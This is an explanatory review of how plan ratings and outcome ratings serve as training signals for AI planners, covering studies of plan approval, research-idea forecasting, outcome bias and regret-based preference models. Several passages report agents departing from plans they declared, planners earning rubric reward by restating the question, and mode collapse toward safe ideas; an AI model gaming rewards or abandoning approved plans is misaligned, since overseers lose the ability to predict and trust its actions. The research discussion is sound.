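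Habit seems to have misled users on a basketball problem. A player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most users preferred to work out the totals over all games and divide at the end. The other plan was to divide first, which gives 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9, or three three-pointers. Everyone who followed that plan got the right answer, compared with 30 percent of those who followed the popular one. Both plans are mathematically sound, but the popular one involves larger numbers and gives a hurried person more chances to make a mistake.

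Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed runs by people and by the agent, all on plans that had proved especially unhelpful. In most of them, the step was valid but the executor carried it out badly. One plan told the user to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per bracelet, and the user counted six letters instead of seven. Someone checking that plan for errors would find none. But the plan may be partly at fault, because a planner can make such slips less likely, for example by having the user count the letters in a separate step.

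### Results from one executor used for another

In Planorama, the plan that helped people more also helped the agent more in 60 percent of pairs. The agent didn't tire or lose count as people did, and its search tool returned only extracts of pages that people could read in full. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, especially as the agent's results come from only three runs. But a developer who used GPT-4o to test plans meant for people would have chosen the less helpful plan in many cases.

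Results carry over better between similar executors. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), two frontier AI agents, Luna and Astra, built models from machine data and then used each other's plans. With Astra's plans, Luna's average score over 24 datasets rose from 31.0 to 36.8, closing nearly half of the gap between them. Luna gained an average of 12.2 points on the 18 datasets where Astra had done better, and lost an average of 13.3 on the six where Astra had done worse. The quality of the plans mostly carried over to the new executor.

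Item response theory can help measure how far such results carry over. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats a coding agent's ability as the sum of one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools and prompts. If this sum predicts performance well, a model that outperforms another in one scaffold should also do so in other scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) added a third part for how well a particular model and scaffold fit together. Among models that had run in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 percent and the fit between them for 5 percent.

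The same method could separate a planner's effect from its executor's, but only if developers try different combinations of the two. In the full set of results that Bulut studied, 93 of 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so no statistical method could cleanly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The same problem arises when a planner has only worked with one frozen executor.

Even among AI executors, which of two planners does better can depend on the executor. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) compared how well two language models repaired failed plans. One was a diffusion model, which can revise a text in any order, and the other was a conventional model, which writes from left to right. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the executor, the conventional planner's repairs succeeded more often in both test environments. With Sonnet 5, the better planner depended on the environment, although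 one of those comparisons involved only five failed plans.

Planorama's own results need similar caution because they come from 2024 planners and from questions that take a minute or two to answer. Raters might do worse on longer tasks, because there is more to foresee, or better, because the plans would differ in more obvious ways. No one trained a planner on the two kinds of data either, but we can estimate how much choosing plans by user vote would help. If two plans' success rates differ by 10 percentage points and users pick the better plan 54 percent of the time, following their choice raises the success rate by 0.4 points over choosing at random. If they are right 61 percent of the time, the gain is 1.1 points. Always picking the better plan would raise the rate by 5 points.

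### Approving a plan for an agent to carry out

People more often read a plan that an agent will execute for them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even then. For each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. The tasks were simulated, with no real money.

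He and colleagues split participants into four groups of about 60. Some could edit the plan before it ran, some could approve or correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. At the planning stage, everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers had chosen three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones, and graded every plan from 1 to 5 themselves. These are the results for the 63 people who could change nothing:

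| Task | Researchers' grade | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, although success rates ranged from near zero to near 100%. A planner rewarded for winning these people's trust would have received about the same reward for its flight plan as for its currency plan.

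The currency plan shows how a plan can mislead people. It put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most people seem to have read the plan as if a sensible human assistant would carry it out and make both trades.

He and colleagues measured how well people's trust was calibrated by comparing it with the plans' grades. People scored a point for trusting a plan with a perfect grade or distrusting any other. The average score was 50 percent, the same as someone would get by trusting all six original plans. However, the grades are themselves plan ratings, and they don't always match the outcomes. The credit card plan lost marks for leaving out a step to look up the full card number, so people who trusted it were counted as wrong, even though it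 worked 78 percent of the time. People were counted as right for trusting the Japan plan, which got full marks but almost always failed because the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Across all groups, a third of the runs with perfect plans failed. In nearly all of these, the assistant got an action's details wrong or produced no valid action. Plans graded 3 or 4 succeeded 59 percent of the time and perfect plans 67 percent, so fixing a moderate flaw in the plan may have mattered less than having a better executor. The comparison is rough because grades varied mostly between tasks, and some tasks were harder than others.

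### When edits helped

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from 0 to between 10 and 13 percent, because a few people noticed that they had to split the step. On the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, success fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who could edit but not supervise the execution. Among people who could supervise, success was 89 percent without plan editing and 82 percent with it. Editing made no significant difference to success on the other four tasks, and the average plan grade fell slightly. Some decline was almost inevitable, since edits to a perfect plan could not raise its grade.

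Edits are useful feedback only if people make them in the right places, and here they often didn't. A planner that learned from the alarm edits as corrections would have moved away from a plan that worked. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

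Correcting actions as they happened worked better on the Japan trip, where the fault lay in the execution. Success rose from 6 to 23 percent among people who could check each action but not edit the plan, though most of their runs still failed. They could see which itinerary the assistant had picked and no longer had to predict it. Averaged over all six tasks, success rates ranged from 47 to 56 percent across the four groups and did not differ significantly.

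In this study the agent at least worked from the plan that people had read, but other agents depart from theirs. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models their own plans as text and let them act freely. On simulated household tasks, the models carried out the planned steps in order in only 22 to 27 percent of runs, even when the scoring allowed extra actions between steps. They almost never did so with plans of eight or more steps. When an agent abandons its plan, it is hard to infer much about the approved plan from the outcome, or about the agent's actions from the rating.

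Professional developers now review agents' plans routinely, and many do so quickly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or approving plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, then read the resulting code line by line. If a company logged that developer's acceptance as a plan rating, it would be recording a decision to wait and judge the code.

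A better interface can change what reviewers pay attention to. Felder and colleagues built one that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests so that a developer can challenge each one directly. Sixteen developers tried both this interface and the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With the new interface, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but the reviews took longer.

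## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Research proposals usually get a closer reading than coding plans, partly because a bad one can waste months of work. Expert ratings of proposals were still a poor guide to results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. The AI's ideas were rated clearly higher as proposals, but not after researchers had carried them out.

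### The same ideas, scored twice

The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts and the AI agent proposed new ways of prompting language models to improve qualities such as factual accuracy or safety. Each project had to be small enough to finish within three months. Other experts scored the written proposals from 1 to 10, and these scores are the plan ratings.

For the second study, each executor named topics they wanted to work on, and Si and colleagues assigned them a random idea from those topics without revealing who had written it. Executors could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, then handed in their code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects, with four or five reviews per project.

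These are the average scores:

| | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, executed | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers score a proposal's effectiveness by how well they expect the method to work, and a finished project's by how well the method did against existing ones. On the form for finished projects, a 3 means the method was mostly on par with existing methods, a 5 means mixed results and a 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests. On average, reviewers expected the AI ideas to improve on existing methods, but scored the finished projects somewhere between on par and mixed results.

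AI ideas lost significantly more points than human ideas on all four measures. For effectiveness, AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and human ideas by 0.05, a difference of 1.83. Most of that difference came from AI ideas losing the 1.17-point lead they had as proposals. The remaining 0.66 points is how far they were behind human ideas after both were carried out.

The AI ideas' lower scores after execution could easily be due to chance. When each idea counts once, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were equal) is 0.27 for effectiveness and no lower than 0.17 for any other measure. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the difference is significant on every measure except novelty. But the reviews of one project all concern the same idea, executor and experiments, so they are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study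 gives good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI's proposals relative to the human ones, and much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

### Why the proposals looked better

Many proposal reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers who assume success leave out the chance of failure, which SayCan accounted for by multiplying the usefulness of a skill by the chance that the robot could complete it.

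This mistake favors ambitious proposals. An ambitious idea might deserve an 8 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, with a 30 percent chance of working, which gives it an expected score of 4.5. A more modest idea that deserves a 6 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, with a 60 percent chance of working, has an expected score of 4.8. Reviewers who assume both ideas will work will give them an 8 and a 6. These numbers are made up, but they produce the same pattern as the study, with a large lead before execution and a small deficit afterward.

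Proposal reviewers also paid little attention to the design of the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalize. Some of these weaknesses must have been visible in the proposals, which included step-by-step experiment plans.

Language models can be just as lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B identified only 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound, and it passed every one they considered sound. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. The experts also judged the text alone, so the comparison doesn't show which proposals would have worked.

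Changes made during execution explain little of the drop. Executors made an average of 3.1 changes to AI ideas and 2.9 to human ideas, all to details of the experiments. The most damaging change was replacing human evaluation with automatic scoring in six AI ideas, which executors did to save time and money. One of these proposals would have had native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. A reviewer of the proposal, who assumed a much larger budget than the executor had, thought this could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized its absence. Even without these six ideas, the AI ideas' effectiveness score still falls by 1.92 points.

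The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because the methods stayed the same. Ideas that lost more points for effectiveness also tended to lose more for novelty (correlation 0.43). Disappointing results may have led reviewers to judge everything else more harshly, or the finished papers may have made it easier to see how much a method resembled earlier work.

### One executor per idea

Within each group, the ideas that scored well as proposals were not reliably the ones that scored well after execution. These are the correlations between the two sets of scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

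| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

These correlations come from only 24 ideas, so they don't show that proposal ratings are worthless. An observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The −0.32 for excitement, which if real would mean that AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become less exciting projects, is also compatible with zero.

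Noise in the scores also pulls the correlations toward zero. Each idea was carried out once, by one person, so its score reflects that person's skill and luck as well as the idea. Reviewers also differ in strictness. If half of the variation in each set of scores were noise, a perfect correlation between the underlying qualities would show up as 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.25. Measuring how much of the variation is noise would require several people to execute the same idea independently, at about 100 hours each.

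Comparing the group averages is much more reliable than comparing two single projects. Suppose that an executor's skill and luck typically shift a project's score by 1.5 points. This would typically create a false difference of about 2.1 points between two single projects, but less than 0.5 between the averages of 24 and 19 projects, and random assignment makes that difference equally likely to favor either group. The 1.83-point difference in how far the effectiveness scores fell is well above 0.5, but the final deficit of 0.66 is not far above it.

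Other checks also suggest that the two groups of ideas got similar treatment. Reviewers rated the finished projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and gave the code the same average score. Executors of human ideas worked longer (113 hours, compared with 94 for AI ideas) but were less familiar with their topics. However, a project can follow the original idea and still be carried out badly, so these ratings don't show whether a particular idea failed because of its executor.

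Twenty-three of the 66 people who signed up as executors did not finish. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of these withdrawals to personal reasons. In the other case, Si and colleagues ended the project because the idea was so vague that the executor had to invent parts of the method. The outcome scores leave out this idea, even though its plan clearly failed.

The executor matters less when the plan is precise. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each implemented the same 66 ideas for improving a machine-learning program. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread. Most of the large differences came from ideas that left choices open, such as which extra data to use, or from runs that failed for one of the models. A 100-hour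 research project leaves many more choices open, so its executor probably matters more.

### Forecasting which idea will win

Experts do no better when they only have to pick the more effective of two ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas that published papers had compared on the same benchmarks. They showed 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, with five people judging each pair. The majority choice was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent. Even the best forecasters on each topic, picked after the results were known, were right only 60 percent of the time.

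Each expert sided with the majority of their five-person group 75 percent of the time, barely more than the 69 percent expected if all five had guessed at random. The experts seem to have had little idea which method would win, and combining their guesses did not produce a good prediction.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4 percent. That sample is too small to be sure it beats the experts, but it also got 77 percent right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1 without the training got 51.9 percent, so the difference came from learning how earlier ideas had turned out.

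The trained system was then tested on 33 cases built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the same line of research as the ideation–execution study. It got 21 right (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each case compared a new idea with the standard method it was meant to beat, so the system was predicting whether an idea would work at all. That is useful for filtering proposals, but choosing between two promising ones is a different task. And if most of the new ideas failed, always predicting failure would also score well.

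Later work also found that training on results helps. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the winner 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training.

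By October 2026, the best general-purpose models could make useful predictions about how well ideas would work, without special training. Bansal and colleagues asked five of them to predict how 269 ideas would change a program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the ideas. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual changes. The researchers estimated that running only its top-ranked idea would achieve about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea available.

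The test was probably easier than judging research proposals, because the models saw the finished code for each idea and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. Real proposals all aim to improve something, so a forecaster can't learn much from their intent.

A model can also agree with experts without being able to forecast results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, while another researcher would match it an estimated 77 percent of the time. A model that reached 77 percent would be a better substitute for human plan raters, but it would repeat their mistakes about which ideas work.

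### Training on rubrics

Goel and colleagues trained a research planner only on ratings of its plans, using checklists drawn from published papers. Each plan's reward was the share of about ten checklist items it satisfied. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as having a clear rationale and no overlooked flaws. Human experts rated the trained planner's plans 7.89 out of 10 for usefulness on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans.

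One guideline was that a plan should be efficient in cost and effort. The training grader's scores on this guideline rose during training, while the stronger outside grader's scores fell. Goel and colleagues conclude that the training grader was bad at judging efficiency. Inefficient plans would be harder to carry out for an executor with limited time and money, and the outside grader's falling scores fit the human experts' view that the trained planner's plans were less feasible.

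A planner can also earn rubric reward by repeating the question. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a checklist item repeats the research goal's requirement that the method be fully automated. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this leakage by taking the task from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experiments. They report that 3.7 percent of their criteria leak into the question, compared with 12 to 34 percent in existing datasets. With the same training recipe, planners trained on their data won 58.1 percent of three-way comparisons, compared with 28.2 percent for planners trained on an older dataset. But even with a cleaner checklist, the planner's reward doesn't depend on whether its method would work.

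### Training on experiments

In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained a planner on what happened when a frozen executor tried the planner's ideas. The executor builds a machine-learning program and asks the planner for help when it gets stuck. The training set had 1,000 such moments from ten tasks. An idea earned a reward of 1 if the program's score improved, 0 if it didn't or if the code failed, and −1 if the planner had used the wrong format.

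The team then tested the planner on 51 new tasks, with scores from 0 to 100 based on how human competitors had done:

| Executor | No planner | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6 | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 25.2 | 29.8 |

Training the planner helped with both executors, although one is far more capable than the other. After training, the planner proposed more changes to the input data, which tended to work, and fewer changes to how the model trains, which were less reliable. The team ran ideas on 128 graphics processors in parallel to get the training rewards quickly.

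The reward is the same for a tiny improvement and a breakthrough, so it favors safe ideas. A reward that measures the size of the improvement can also favor safe ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned each idea into code, and the reward was the measured result, or zero if the code failed. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve math problems. Over 40 rounds of 256 ideas each, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not get better. The final average was still below the unmodified method's 0.480 because so many ideas failed and scored zero.

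On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the planner nearly stopped exploring. Two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often when executed, and the planner's reasoning became shorter.

Training on average reward can favor a trivial change over an ambitious idea that is more accurate when it runs, because failed runs count as zero. Suppose the ambitious idea reaches 60 percent accuracy, but the executor gets it to run only 40 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.24. A trivial change that leaves accuracy at 48 percent and runs 90 percent of the time averages 0.43. A researcher would prefer the ambitious idea, because one successful run is enough to get the higher accuracy.

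This preference for easy ideas depends on the executor. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote code for its own ideas on the math task, 84 percent ran successfully, compared with 42 percent when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. A planner trained with GPT-5 as its executor would have received no reward for many ideas that another executor could have carried out.

Si, Yang and colleagues got better results by using the experiments to search for good ideas without training the planner. They repeatedly showed a model the most successful ideas so far and asked for variations and some new ideas. This raised accuracy on the math task from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. The search keeps the best result, so failed attempts use computing time but don't steer the search away from ambitious ideas.

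### Learning from past results

Developers can avoid running every idea by training a reward model on results they already have. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, did this at Alibaba using a company's history of code changes. They first trained a planner to imitate changes that had worked. They then trained a reward model on both successes and failures, and used its predictions to train the planner further.

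The planner's output again narrowed toward a few kinds of ideas, and it narrowed more when the reward model was more accurate. The most common type of idea made up 49.1 percent of the output with a reward model that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55 percent of the time, 58.8 percent with one that was correct 67 percent of the time, and 62.5 percent with one that was correct 83 percent of the time. To counter this, Zou and colleagues reduced the reward for types of ideas that usually score well, except for the best idea of each type.

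The researchers then implemented the planner's ideas for a working recommendation system. With the correction, the planner's first idea succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for human experts and 31 percent for GPT-5.5. At least one of its first three ideas succeeded 83 percent of the time, up from 79 percent without the correction. The planner had the advantage of training on records of what had worked before, but this test did measure its success by running the ideas.

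None of these studies trained the same planner on both rubrics and experiments and then carried out its plans, so they don't show how much better one signal is than the other. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some evidence of how much testing helps, by comparing people and AI agents on the same problem. The agents tested and revised their methods as they looked for ways to train models out of faults such as deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method in one attempt. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap in safety scores and the people closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic. The people might have done much better with the same chance to test and revise. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

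## How raters treat luck when they know the result

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge the decision by its result, even when the result was due to chance. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) measured it in five experiments on medical decisions and gambles. An outcome rater with this bias may mark down a good plan because one run was unlucky.

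### The same decision with good and bad results

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it". The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

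Every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people online only one version of the bypass case. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The table gives the average ratings and the effect size d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

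| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects. The effects in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

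Raters may not agree that luck should be ignored. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. In the replication, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant the outcome should definitely count. Participants had just rated the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they too rated successful decisions higher (d = 0.64).

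Outcome bias may not extend to judgments of how ethical a decision was. An earlier study found that chance results sway these judgments, but the preregistered study *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce that finding.

### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. If a physician knows things about the patient that the rater does not, a death is some reason to suspect that the physician overlooked a warning sign. Baron and Hershey accept this, and call it bias only when raters already know everything relevant that the decision maker knew.

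A single result should change a rater's estimate of a plan more when the rater knows less about the plan, and outcome raters usually know little. Suppose a rater starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The rater's best estimate is 50 percent before any run, 67 percent after one success and 33 percent after one failure. If the rater has instead seen the plan succeed in 10 of 20 runs, the estimate should also be 50 percent, but one more success should raise it only to 52 percent.

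Three of the experiments were designed to rule out this kind of inference. In one, 40 participants rated decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel and were told that they knew everything the decision maker knew. In one gamble, a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such gambles, ratings averaged 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

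The rating also depended on the result of the gamble when the man turned it down. When he took the sure $200 instead, the rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Raters who compare the results of two plans are in a similar position, since they see how lucky each plan was.

In another experiment, a physician chose whether to operate, but the staff of a large hospital performed the surgery, and the stated risks were the hospital's. This resembles a planner with a frozen executor whose success rate the raters know. Baron and Hershey left out decision ratings from anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining 29 participants still rated decisions 2.9 points higher after a good result, on a scale from −30 to 30. They also rated the physician's likely future competence 3.4 points higher out of 100. An earlier experiment with similar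 cases, but without the separate surgical staff, had found differences of 3.5 to 5.0 points in the decision ratings.

In the last experiment, the decision with the bad result was the better one. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, which is half red. Switching is a mistake after a red card, because the unknown deck now looks more than half red, but it is the right choice after a black card. Each student read about either two wins or two losses. Of the 29 who read about wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

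Baron and Hershey concede that participants may still have doubted that they knew everything relevant. Such doubt seems unlikely with a roulette wheel, but it could explain part of the large effect in the replication. Aiyer and colleagues used the original bypass case, which does not identify the surgeon, so some participants may have taken a death as a sign of a poor surgeon. In a pilot study that also omitted this detail, Baron and Hershey's participants had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to consider the outcome.

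For training, outcome bias is mainly a source of noise. Suppose raters gave every operation the physician ratings from the replication, 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. An operation that succeeds 92 percent of the time would average 1.70, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time would average 1.54. The safer operation would average only 0.16 points higher, whereas a single result shifts the rating by 1.36. But if raters ignored results altogether and judged a plan exactly as they would have before it ran, their outcome ratings would be the same as plan ratings and would provide no information about the real executor.

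### Reward collected and regret

In reinforcement learning, raters often compare two recordings of an agent at work. To learn from their choices, developers have to assume something about what the raters prefer. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the recording in which the agent collected more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead choose the recording with less regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

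regret = the sum over all steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the average future reward from situation s if the agent always makes the best possible decision. Q\*(s, a) is the average if the agent first takes action a and then makes the best possible decisions. The usual logistic formula for pairs then gives the probability of each choice, using negative regret as each run's score.

Suppose an agent can take a 10 percent chance of 100 or a sure 30. The gamble is worth 10 on average, so its Q\* is 10. The sure option has a Q\* of 30, which is also V\*, the value of the best choice. There are three possible recordings:

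| Recording | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, wins | 100 | 20 |
| Gamble, loses | 0 | 20 |
| Sure option | 30 | 0 |

A rater who judges by reward collected ranks the winning gamble first. A rater who judges by regret ranks the sure option first and the winning and losing gambles equal, because the decision to gamble was the same in both.

More comparisons do not always correct for luck when raters judge by the reward collected. If they always pick the larger reward, the sure option wins 90 percent of comparisons between single runs, and it would still win 90 percent if the prize were 400. With that prize, the gamble would be the better choice, worth 40 on average, but a reward model trained on those comparisons would score it lower. This problem doesn't arise when a run can only succeed or fail, because the plan with the higher success rate then also wins more comparisons.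 Where results vary in size, developers could ask raters to score each result on a scale, so that a prize of 400 counts for more than a prize of 100.

Knox and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons of results may not show whether a risk is worth taking, if raters always choose the larger reward. In their example, the choice is between a sure 0 and a coin toss that either loses 10 or wins a prize. The toss is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet these raters rank the three results in the same order either way. Raters who go by regret would reverse their ranking when the prize passes 10. If raters who go by reward are occasionally inconsistent, their choices can reveal something about the sizes of the differences, because people waver over small differences and hardly ever over large ones.

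### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having them judge a delivery van's moves on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses a point or two. The grid also has coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared pairs of recordings of up to three moves. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

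Regret predicted those choices modestly better than reward collected did. Its prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward collected and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57 percent, and the reward-collected model about 54 percent.

With training sets of about 90 choices or fewer, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned with the other model. With about 180 or more, reward functions from both models always did.

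However, nothing in this game happens by chance, so the experiment says little about luck. Regret probably did better because people look ahead. Two recordings may each cost three points, but if one van ends up next to the destination and the other next to a sheep, most people will prefer the first. In a game without chance, regret takes this into account because it equals

V\*(start) − (reward collected + V\*(end))

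When outcomes depend on chance, this formula no longer measures regret. The winning gamble scores 30 − (100 + 0) = −70, which is better than the sure option's 0, so a rater who followed the formula would reward luck. Ratings from the delivery game can't show whether a rater follows the formula or judges only the decisions.

Outcome raters usually see finished runs, which have no future steps to consider. For two finished runs from the same start, the regret and reward-collected models can make different predictions only if the game involves chance, which this experiment left out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how researchers ask.

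### Instructions, training and the wording of the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested that idea with the same delivery game. They tried to steer some groups toward reward collected and others toward regret, and compared them with control groups. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each model:

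| Method | Reward collected, control | Reward collected, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing raters the numbers | 49 | 75 | 56 | 76 |
| Training | 54 | 76 | 69 | 75 |
| Training, then a different game | 60 | 86 | 73 | 73 |
| Rewording the question | 55 | 65 | 70 | 69 |
| Rewording, in a game with chance | – | – | 66 | 61 |

Showing raters the numbers worked in both directions, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. But the researchers could calculate those numbers only because they had set the rewards themselves, and developers who already knew the correct rewards would not need raters.

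Training also worked for both measures, regret and reward collected. Participants learned to calculate one of them and practiced on 12 pairs with feedback. The regret group did not carry the skill over to a second game with spaceships and asteroids, perhaps because the calculation was tiring; they reported more difficulty concentrating than the reward-collected group. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the regret group averaged 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the reward-collected group.

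This training would not necessarily make raters ignore luck. To keep the calculation simple, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught the regret group to compare paths by their "biggest possible final score" (the points so far plus the most the van could still earn) and choose the highest. When chance plays no part, this ranks paths the same way regret does. In the gamble, it would rank the winning ticket first, at 100 points to 30. Developers who want raters to discount luck would have to teach them to compare the odds at the time of the decision.

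Rewording the question is the easiest way to influence raters' choices. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Raters asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" were more likely to choose the path that had collected more reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, but the control group's choices already matched those predicted by regret 70 percent of the time, which left less room for improvement.

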